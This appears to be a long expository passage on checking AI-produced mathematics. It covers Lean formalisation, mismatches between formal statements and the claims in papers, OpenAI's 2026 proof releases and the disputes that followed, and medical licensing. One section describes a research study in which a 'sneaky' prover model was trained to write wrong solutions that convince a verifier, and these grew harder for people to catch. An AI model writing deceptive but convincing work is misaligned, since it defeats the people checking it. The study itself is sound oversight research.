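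Even experts can struggle to check a mathematical proof. Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express recounted in October 2026 that referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years checking it but could not certify the proof as a whole. The head of the panel said the referees were 99 per cent certain that it was correct.

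The full proof appeared in 2006. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) lists errors in it, so the referees had been right to hold back the last 1 per cent, but the conclusion survived. Hales had announced in 2003 that he would produce a formal proof, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes the finished work, written in two older languages, HOL Light and Isabelle. An ordinary processor can check the main statement, which reduces the conjecture to three heavy calculations, in about five hours. The team verified those calculations separately.

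By Hales's account, formalising the proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Only those who came afterwards could check it easily. They still gained a great deal, because they can run the files on another computer instead of asking a second panel of referees to start again from the first page.

AI has since made formal proofs much easier to write. In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues still wrote that formalising research took months or years of expert effort, even with AI assistance. In September, The Indian Express reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. Claude followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof, so it was translating existing mathematics into a formal language, which is called autoformalisation, rather than discovering a new proof.

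Nobody is going to read 13 million lines of formal proof, but to trust the result, a reader only has to compare its formal statement with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Formal proof helps most with theorems like this one, which have long proofs and short statements. A theorem about fluids is harder to compare because its statement depends on definitions of derivatives, smoothness and energy, all of which have to be right.

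### What can still be wrong after a successful check?

If the kernel is free of bugs, a successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the formal definitions, but that statement may not be the one anyone wanted. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of an AI that is asked to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean would accept its proof, because there are infinitely many primes.

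They also describe a real case in which Meta said, in spring 2026, that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with some 45,000 verified declarations. One Lean user examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and reported that he couldn't find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Another said that the successfully translated parts of an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Lean's public library. Both were forum comments about single books and may not apply to the rest. But Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful, and those systems evidently missed a great deal.

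Wrong definitions are harder to notice. Suppose a text defines n as the smallest whole number that is not the sum of two whole numbers, counting 0 as a whole number. There is no such number, since every whole number is itself plus 0. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a formal version of the text can use n = 0 and include valid proofs about it. A reader who sees a verified theorem about n will assume that n exists. Lean has many such conventions, such as dividing 1 by 0 to give 0, and they lead to what its users call "junk" theorems.

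The formal proof may also use a different argument from the one people read. Bastounis and colleagues show this with a statement about a cubic:

Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. Then p(x) is never negative when x is −1 or more.

The statement is true, but their proof of it is wrong. They claim that −1 is a double root of p and 1 is a single root, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that neither factor is negative. Substituting x = 0 shows that the factorisation is wrong, because p(0) is 1 and the factorisation gives −1. Even if the factorisation were right, the conclusion would not follow, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

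The researchers gave this proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument as code that Lean would accept. Astra returned a correct proof based on the true factorisation, p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so the statement follows. A student who had submitted the wrong proof would now have a verified theorem and might well think that Lean had accepted his factorisation too.

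Astra could not have done everything it was asked to do, because Lean's kernel will reject any faithful translation of a wrong proof. An AI that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it therefore has to abandon the original argument if it is wrong, and may abandon a correct one if another is easier to write. Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, not against the paper, so the existence of a formal proof is good evidence for the theorem but poor evidence for the paper's own argument.

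### Four derivatives or five?

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI released a paper in ordinary mathematical language together with a Lean formalisation. Lemma 8.6 of the paper limits how large the derivatives of one function can be, given the derivatives of the function it is calculated from. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5. The Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more about the input.

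The paper's four-derivative bound may well be correct. It depends on summing a series whose terms shrink as the inverse cube of the frequency, and in two dimensions the sum converges if the terms shrink appreciably faster than the inverse square. The Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which is safer but requires an extra derivative, so it neither supports nor undermines the four-derivative bound. The paper and the Lean proof also differ on a second estimate, of the fluid's pressure, in both the bound and the method of proof.

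The researchers accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they make no claim about whether the paper's argument is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can probably ignore the mismatch, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in her own work has to check it herself.

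Bastounis and colleagues also build on the example of the number that doesn't exist to prove a result about faithful translation. The result concerns polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients and at least ten unknowns. For each equation, n is defined as the smallest value of the first unknown for which the others have no solution in whole numbers. A faithful translator should accept this definition if n exists and refuse it if n doesn't. No program can decide this correctly for every equation, even with a device that solves the halting problem (whether a given program will ever stop).

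The paper constructs versions that are harder still, without limit, by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition. It sums this up by calling faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem", where "any computational problem" means any problem with a finite rating on a scale that counts how many successive limits a computer would have to take to reach the answer.

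The phrase overstates the theorem, which concerns a translator that must return the right verdict on every text in an infinite family. A translator that sometimes answered "I can't tell" could still be faithful whenever it did translate, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate. Human translators face the same limit. Authors who define a number usually prove that it exists, and a translator could refuse any definition without such a proof.

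The theorem also doesn't explain what happened with Navier–Stokes. When the researchers pointed Astra to Lemma 8.6 and asked about discrepancies, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. They confirmed such findings by hand, work they describe as delicate and very slow. Comparing a paper with its formal version is therefore laborious but possible, and a company that publishes both could be required to say which lemmas match.

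### Training a source to be checkable

Much useful reasoning will never be formalised, so researchers have also tried to make ordinary solutions easier to check. Barkallah and colleagues had an AI rewrite proofs as small blocks in plain language, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then judge each block separately. On competition problems, this method and a plain AI judge each found about 90 per cent of the errors, but the block method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, the block method found more of the errors than the plain judge did.

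Unlike a kernel, an AI judge can misread a block. Rewriting the argument can also change it, just as translating it into Lean can. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that an AI verifier working near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments or miss flaws in bad ones.

Another approach is to train the source itself. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied models that solved grade-school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). When they trained a model only to get the right answer, it became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

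The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover was sometimes given a helpful role, where it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and sometimes a sneaky role, where it was rewarded for wrong solutions that did so. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the researchers repeated the process with the improved verifier. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and people judged them more reliably. This is encouraging because nobody had trained the model on human judgements of clarity. But people also found the sneaky solutions harder to catch as training went on, although the researchers say this part of the study may have been flawed.

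Solutions that were easier to check were less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the checkable model was about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only on correct answers. A hospital would not want to give up that much accuracy for clearer explanations if it could check only a few of them.

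Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss in accuracy by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The solver alone answered 57.0 per cent of problems correctly, the two models together 56.9 per cent, and Kim and Lee's version of the older method 22.3 per cent. The models were small and old. No people took part, so nobody knows whether the rewritten solutions were easier for a person to check.

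Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, even if it changes the reasoning. By this measure, 99.8 per cent of translations were faithful. The translator can therefore supply a better argument than the one it received, as Astra did with the cubic. That is harmless if the audience only wants to know whether the answer is right, but misleading if it wants to know how the solver reached it.

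*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reports how often much weaker models could finish a problem when given parts of a stronger model's solution, using 84,396 worked solutions from 12 more recent open models. More accurate models tended to be less helpful, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and came eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a developer can achieve a good deal of both. Helping a weaker model finish a correct solution is also different from helping it notice a wrong one, and the study's measure only partly predicted the second, mainly in mathematics and logic.

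### How far does the remedy reach?

Mathematics is the field best suited to proof that is easy to check, and some software comes close. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that exact checkers exist for final answers in mathematics and for code with tests, but not for most open-ended answers. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. A formal proof can cover every case, provided someone can state exactly what the program should do, which is easy to get wrong. For example, if the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Nobody can write a complete specification for a program that is meant to be pleasant to use.

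Experimental results can also be easier to check than to find, but checking them costs more and proves less. Suppose a source searches 10,000 compounds for one that kills a bacterium, and a laboratory charges £1,000 to test each. Testing them all would cost £10 million, while testing only the one the source recommends would cost £1,000. The laboratory can repeat the test without understanding how the source chose the compound. But contamination or bad luck could make the result wrong, and killing the bacterium in a dish doesn't show that the compound will cure a patient. A clinical trial to find out could take years, and many patients will need an answer sooner.

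A source cannot prove that a forecast is right until the event happens. It can show its data and calculations, and the audience can check both, but a correct calculation from a wrong assumption can still give a wrong forecast. For eclipses, the assumptions are well-tested laws of motion, so checking the calculation is nearly enough. A forecast of next year's house prices depends on assumptions about people's behaviour that nobody can test in the same way, so the audience has to rely on the forecaster's record.

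Judgements of policy or value may have no definite truth to prove, and Zhang and colleagues exclude such claims from their method. An audience can still ask for proof of the parts that can be proved, such as whether a budget adds up or a cited study contains the figure attributed to it. It then has to check that the source also answers the original question.

Lean could help the patient with the swollen artery a little by verifying the earlier calculation that she should agree to surgery even if the surgeon was right only 40 per cent of the time. But it could not verify the 40 per cent figure or determine how much she would mind an operation she did not need.

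## What happened when an AI produced mathematics faster than mathematicians could read it?

Mathematicians are better equipped than almost any other profession to check a stranger's claims, but in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI gave them more claims than they could read. It announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, published 722 manuscripts on 6 October and announced three more major results on 26 October. Readers had to judge both the proofs, which an AI model wrote, and the company's account of how the model had found them and whose work it had used. Lean can check a proof, but nobody has a comparable way to check the company's account.

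### From Erdős to Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's earlier record was mixed. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published.

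In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Mathematicians examined and tidied up the proof, and Bloom wrote that people still played a vital part in digesting and improving it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. In August the company released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

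The Navier–Stokes result was much bigger. It concerns one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed that a fluid that starts at rest and is then pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. No real fluid can do this, so at that point the equations would no longer describe one. Either a proof that such breakdowns never happen or an example of one would solve the official problem, and OpenAI said it had an example.

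OpenAI says it started on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. A group of about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working at once, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* put the computing cost at 6 to 10 million dollars.

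Few mathematicians doubted the theorem, because the Lean code compiled. But the paper ran to 166 dense pages, and experts told NPR they had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. Bastounis and colleagues also found places where the paper and the Lean code differ. Mathematicians were confident of the conclusion within weeks, unlike the referees of the Kepler proof, but hardly anybody could explain why it was true.

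### Whose idea was it?

The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, released a related result. They had used several AI tools, including OpenAI's, to show that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down under a smooth force. According to Scientific American, the approach OpenAI's model used came originally from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

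Buckmaster told NPR there was a lot of circumstantial evidence that OpenAI had known more about his work than it admitted. He also said the company had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. The Next Web reported that OpenAI disputes his account of how its work began. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before they made it public, and it recognises their priority on the Euler result. It adds that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. According to some news reports, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI accessed his data, but he has said he does not know whether it did.

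The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A rumour that somebody has solved a problem is valuable even to a rival who never sees a draft, because he learns that the problem can be solved and is worth millions of dollars of computing. OpenAI admits that a rumour prompted its effort. A Lean file cannot show where an idea came from, so finding out whether OpenAI learned anything more specific would require records of messages, prompts and training data, most of which only OpenAI holds.

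Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. A researcher who avoids the tools may lose to a rival who uses them, but using them means relying on the company's word about what happens to her drafts.

### The medallists' letter

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published an open letter on 11 September. They called the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians "severely misaligned", according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Companies treat famous problems as tests of their models, whereas mathematicians use them to reach understanding and train students. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes the medallists' complaint that companies rush to announce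 solutions without isolating the new ideas or citing the work those solutions rest on.

Their argument would hold even if every proof were correct. Few people besides mathematicians use a theorem about abstract geometry, and mathematicians mostly want the ideas in its proof so they can apply them elsewhere. If nobody can extract those ideas, they gain little from a correct proof beyond knowing that the theorem is true. The argument is weaker for questions where the answer alone changes what people do, and one of the October results answered such a question.

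### Advisers without a vote

OpenAI responded to the letter by approaching some mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians agreed with the company to set up their own group instead, and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The members are unpaid. They publish their recommendations and offer them to any AI company whose models may affect mathematics, but they have no power to make decisions at those companies. According to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*, the group also will not advise on the pace of OpenAI's internal work.

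In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that members had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. He expected companies to ignore the group when it suited them and to use its statements for publicity. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had by then endorsed the medallists' letter, which asked AI companies to deal with these problems. He joined anyway because he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse when one of those companies asked how.

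The group's first recommendations came out on 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had answered its survey. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. If they carry on, it asks them to do the following for any result that no person yet understands:

- search the literature and cite earlier work, even if the model found the same ideas by itself
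- rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper
- deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls
- publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalise the proof where possible, and say so clearly where it isn't done
- say how many problems of similar difficulty the model tried and failed to solve
- pay for the work of understanding it, through existing nonprofit bodies that choose the recipients

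Readers need to know how many problems the model failed to solve, just as an investor should ask how many letters a share tipster sent out. A model that solved 372 problems out of 400 would be a very different source from one that solved 372 out of 40,000, but the published papers would look the same.

### Seven hundred papers in a day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 groups of results. Some claimed progress on problems connected with the Riemann hypothesis and the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, both Millennium problems. The company said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice.

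Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described the release in an article that Information Age (2026) republished. OpenAI said it had formalised about 300 of the main results. Within days it had retracted three papers because of an elementary error and amended several others whose mistakes invalidated their results. A senior colleague of Lee's looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper on it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

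Three of the 722 papers were retracted, a rate of 0.4 per cent, but this is weak evidence of how many are wrong. Readers can report errors only in papers they have read, and nobody knows how many that was. A referee who spent a month on each manuscript would need about 60 years to check them all. The 300 formalised results are much more likely to be correct, provided that each formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Readers can check the rest only by working through the text.

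The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release altogether. Its 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical writing, according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*. The association's *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring its first request, which was to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. The statement called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

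The criticism about AGMAI is fair. OpenAI followed the advice on how to release results more closely than the advice not to produce them in this way, and a reader who saw only that it had consulted nine eminent mathematicians would not know this. A boycott is a weaker remedy. It would deprive OpenAI of helpers, but the company had produced most of this work without outside mathematicians, and the papers would still affect the people who boycotted them.

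### Why mathematicians could not leave the papers unread

A mathematician may spend years on one open problem. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about how fast the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum entanglement must win many copies of a game at once. He left a stronger version open, which remained one of his favourite problems until an OpenAI model solved it in August 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls that struggling with the subject as a student taught him that he could solve hard problems. A student who starts on such a problem today without checking whether an AI has already solved it may lose three years. She is also worse off if she abandons a problem because of a claimed solution that turns out to be wrong.

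Announcements without details make this worse. On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model had resolved more than 100 further long-standing problems. For the next two weeks, anyone working on a well-known problem had reason to wonder whether it was among them and had no way to find out.

Another reason was that mathematicians get credit for being first, so a rumour can force them to publish early. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's haste had made him release papers he considered badly written. Scientific American reported from a conference that journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet.

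### Is the Exponential Time Hypothesis false?

One of the three results of 26 October affects people well outside pure mathematics. OpenAI said its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of letters satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". With n letters there are 2ⁿ choices, so 30 letters give about a billion. Some methods are faster than trying every choice, but according to the hypothesis, their worst-case running time must still grow like cⁿ for some fixed number c greater than 1.

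OpenAI claims to have found a subexponential algorithm, meaning one whose running time eventually grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c greater than 1. The algorithm is not fast enough to settle the more famous P versus NP problem. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on 16 October and the company checked it in Lean the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than the paper does, but that this limit still refutes the hypothesis.

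Hundreds of papers prove that if the hypothesis is true, no fast algorithm exists for some task in fields such as databases or computational biology. If the hypothesis is false, those proofs remain valid, but they no longer give anyone a reason to stop looking for a fast algorithm. The answer alone is therefore valuable to researchers, who can act on it without understanding any of OpenAI's proof.

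Its practical value may be small at first. For instance, an algorithm that takes 2 to the power n/log₂n steps is subexponential, but with 1,000 letters and a billion steps a second, it would still run for about 50 trillion years. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes OpenAI's caution that practical improvements will need much more research.

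OpenAI did not include cryptography in the fields it named, and the theorem does not imply that anyone can break a cipher now in use. An attacker can find a 128-bit key by trying up to 2¹²⁸ keys. To use a 3-SAT algorithm instead, she has to describe the whole cipher as a list of conditions, which might take 10,000 letters. The algorithm in the last example would then need about 2⁷⁵⁰ steps, far more than trying every key. A much faster algorithm could threaten ciphers, but a subexponential algorithm is not necessarily that fast.

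When Enter.co reported on the claim on 28 October, nobody independent had validated it. Two days later, Root.cz reported that a review was still being organised. The reviewers are Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, and Ryan Williams of MIT. They said that taking part did not mean they were certifying the result, and they asked OpenAI for all the raw data, which it agreed to publish. CHIP's *30-letnia hipoteza do kosza?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also announced a result against the hypothesis. A second proof found separately would be useful evidence.

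The Lean check makes it likely that OpenAI has proved something substantial. The reviewers still have to confirm that the formal statement measures running time correctly. If it counted a very slow operation as a single step, for example, a slow algorithm would appear fast and the proof would still pass the check.

### Three ways to publish

OpenAI handled its three October results differently, and said it did not yet know which way was best.

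| Result | What the public could see on 26 October | Outside group |
|---|---|---|
| A conjecture about how waves spread, in every dimension | The proof | None appointed |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | The proof and the Lean code | Three computer scientists, to examine and explain it |
| Existence of certain quantum field theories | The announcement only | Five physicists, who would decide when to release the rest |

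Reviewers worked unpaid and could publish what they liked. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that they, not the company, would receive the academic credit for their explanations.

AGMAI had advised against such arrangements the day before. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, AGMAI warned that picking individuals for early access gives some researchers an unfair advantage, lets the company use their reputations and makes a biased choice of reviewers more likely. The same article wrongly says that OpenAI created AGMAI. Hairer had feared that the group would be absorbed into the company's publicity, and this error could give readers that impression even if the company did nothing to encourage it.

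### Five physicists and a million lines of code

The physics result concerns Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations underlying physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists have used the theory for decades with great success, but mathematicians want proof that it is consistent without simplifications. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists in this sense and a proof that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI claimed only the first proof.

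OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form and lead a committee. He recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026). In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the Columbia University mathematical physicist Peter Woit called this a very odd selection, because only Jaffe was an expert in the rigorous construction of such theories. Jaffe was unusually well placed to judge, since he and Witten had written the official description of the problem.

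The committee put its rules in a separate document and promised a full day's notice of any release. In their 3 November update in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code matched the ordinary written proof. People have to make both checks because Lean does not.

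On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean code. They kept back the 1,147-page written proof, saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it, Mint reported. With Lean checking the steps, they could judge the theorem without fully understanding the proof, but they were poorly placed to explain the result to anyone else. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist in Johannesburg, called it "certainty without clarity" in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. The article's headline is stronger than most of the physicists' comments in it.

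Two weeks later the committee disclosed more of its findings. Douglas and colleagues wrote on 25 November that the formal theorem OpenAI had first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. Even if a theorem correctly states that a quantum theory with certain properties exists, a much simpler theory may have the same properties. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. Mint reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s.

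Although OpenAI had chosen the chairman, the committee publicly criticised both OpenAI's theorem and its citations, which is good evidence that the members were acting independently. AGMAI's objection still applies, because a different company could choose a more obliging chairman and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

### Should they have kept the proof back?

The committee argued for holding results because it had found that the theorem was too weak. If OpenAI had published everything on 26 October, many readers would have learned that Lean had verified the theorem, but few would have noticed this weakness. After a short, fixed delay, the proof can be published with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. The committee compared this with arXiv, the website where physicists and mathematicians post papers, whose moderators hold submissions for a few days. It also said it wanted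 a policy it could apply to anyone, not just OpenAI.

Woit and AGMAI both wanted immediate release. The comparison with arXiv supports them more than it supports the committee. When arXiv holds a paper, the public sees neither the title nor the proof, whereas OpenAI had already announced what it had proved. Nobody outside the committee could test the claim against the Lean code for 15 days, or against the written proof for 30 days. Woit also complained that a small group of insiders was gaining access to results and tools that other physicists lacked. In a partly second-hand account in *Getting Access*, he reports hearing that some participants at a physics workshop would not discuss their ideas in front of people connected with AI companies, because they feared the companies would use better models to exploit those ideas.

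The weak theorem shows that the result needed checking, but it doesn't justify keeping the result private during the check. Had it been public, other specialists might have found the same fault, perhaps sooner. A hold makes more sense if the company also says nothing about the result until the hold ends. That would protect readers from an untested claim and give the reviewers time, but other researchers would keep working for a few more weeks on a problem that might already be solved.

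By 25 November the committee had partly conceded. It still thought a short hold was right, but said that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. It suggested that a professional society organise an open discussion, and said it would not delay anything until that had happened. It released all the remaining material, marked each item as unassessed and listed the faults it knew of.

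Woit's other objection is that the theorem doesn't satisfy even the first part of the Millennium problem. Mathematicians often construct a theory like this from a sequence of approximations, such as versions on finer and finer grids. A compactness argument can show that some of the approximations converge to a limit without showing what the limit is like or that there is only one. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, for example, every second term is 0, so those terms have the limit 0, but the other terms have the limit 1. Jaffe and Witten's official description excludes existence proofs of this type unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as having a mass gap and satisfying a standard set of axioms. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of this type and doesn't establish enough about the limit to qualify.

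OpenAI concedes in its paper that it does not prove a unique limit in infinite volume or a mass gap, according to Head Topics. But the committee wrote its stronger tests to establish what kind of theory the limit was, and Jaffe helped to write the exclusion that Woit cites. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", which does not mean that it meets the terms of the prize. Passing the committee's tests makes the theorem more than a bare existence claim, but Woit may still be right about the official wording, and the Clay Institute would have to decide. More computing cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about which theorem the problem asks for.

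His complaint about the rest of the announcement looks stronger. OpenAI had described one construction as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics. After the release, Woit pointed out that the construction contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. Any physicist could have raised this on 26 October if OpenAI had said which construction it meant.

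### What the checking tools left undone

Mathematicians had advantages in these months that hardly any other audience has, and that a patient with a swollen artery lacks entirely. Mathematical claims are definite, Lean can check formal proofs of any length, and thousands of experts cared enough to sign letters and answer surveys. Mathematicians also had time. Witten doubts that the Yang–Mills proof will change how physicists work, so physicists lost little by waiting a month for it.

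They were enough to settle whether the steps of the main formal proofs were valid, which had once been the slowest part of the work. People still had to compare each formal statement with the claim, trace the ideas to their authors and work out why the theorem was true. These tasks went slowly, and OpenAI could speed them up or slow them down by deciding what to publish and when. Mathematicians could check the company's own conduct, including what its models had learned from other people's drafts, no better than any other customer could.

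The committee took about two weeks to satisfy itself about the Yang–Mills statement. Most theorems are much easier to state, but if each of the 372 groups of results from 6 October took as long, one committee would need about 15 years to check them all.

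## Can institutions vouch for the adviser instead of the advice?

When the patient with the swollen artery agrees to the operation, she cannot check her surgeon's reading of the scan. She relies on him and on the institutions that oversee him, none of which has seen the scan. A state board examined him before he could practise, a court can make him pay if he is careless, and inspectors go through his hospital's records every few years.

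Licensing, liability and third-party audits address different failures. Licensing keeps incompetent people from giving advice. Liability penalizes carelessness and cheating afterwards. A third-party audit, done by a body the source does not control, is meant to catch a source that misreports what it has done.

### Who may practise medicine?

In the early 1880s West Virginia refused a licence to Frank Dent, who had practised medicine for about six years, because its board of health did not recognise the college that issued his diploma. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). It reasoned that everyone may need a doctor, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill which he possesses".

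By 1900 almost every state licensed doctors, but many medical schools were businesses that admitted anyone who could pay. The Carnegie Foundation sent Abraham Flexner, a former schoolmaster with no medical training, to inspect all 155 schools in the United States and Canada. In *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910), usually called the Flexner Report, he argued that the United States needed only 31 schools.

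Flexner was a layperson too, so he looked at things a layperson can see, such as what schooling a college required of its students and whether it had laboratories and a hospital. In his autobiography he recalled an osteopathic college in Iowa where the doors marked "anatomy" and "physiology" were locked. He came back later, gave the janitor five dollars to open them, and found a desk, a small blackboard and some chairs in each room.

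The United States had about 160 medical schools in 1904, 131 in 1910 and 85 in 1920. Schools were already closing before the report, as state boards demanded longer and more expensive courses, and the report probably sped up the closures.

One account of this history is that the profession and the states screened out bad doctors because patients could not recognise them. The other is that doctors used the states to get rid of competitors. The American Medical Association had already graded the same schools, and the secretary of its education council accompanied Flexner on many of his visits. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that control over medical schools let the association limit the number of doctors and so keep fees high. He would have let the state certify the doctors it thought competent and left patients free to consult anyone else.

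The school closures also limited who could become a doctor. Five of the seven medical schools for Black students closed in these years. Campbell and colleagues (2020) estimated that those five could have trained about 35,000 more doctors by 2019. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates over a century, but even a fraction of that number would have been a large loss to patients whom many white doctors would not treat.

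Research on licensing supports both accounts, though for different rules. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that when American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by roughly 7 per cent. But *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) found that Air Force recruits from states with strict dental licensing had no better teeth than other recruits, although dentists in those states charged more. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found that rules requiring a doctor to supervise experienced nurses when they treat patients raised the price of a child's check-up by between 3 and 16 per cent and had no detectable effect on infant deaths.

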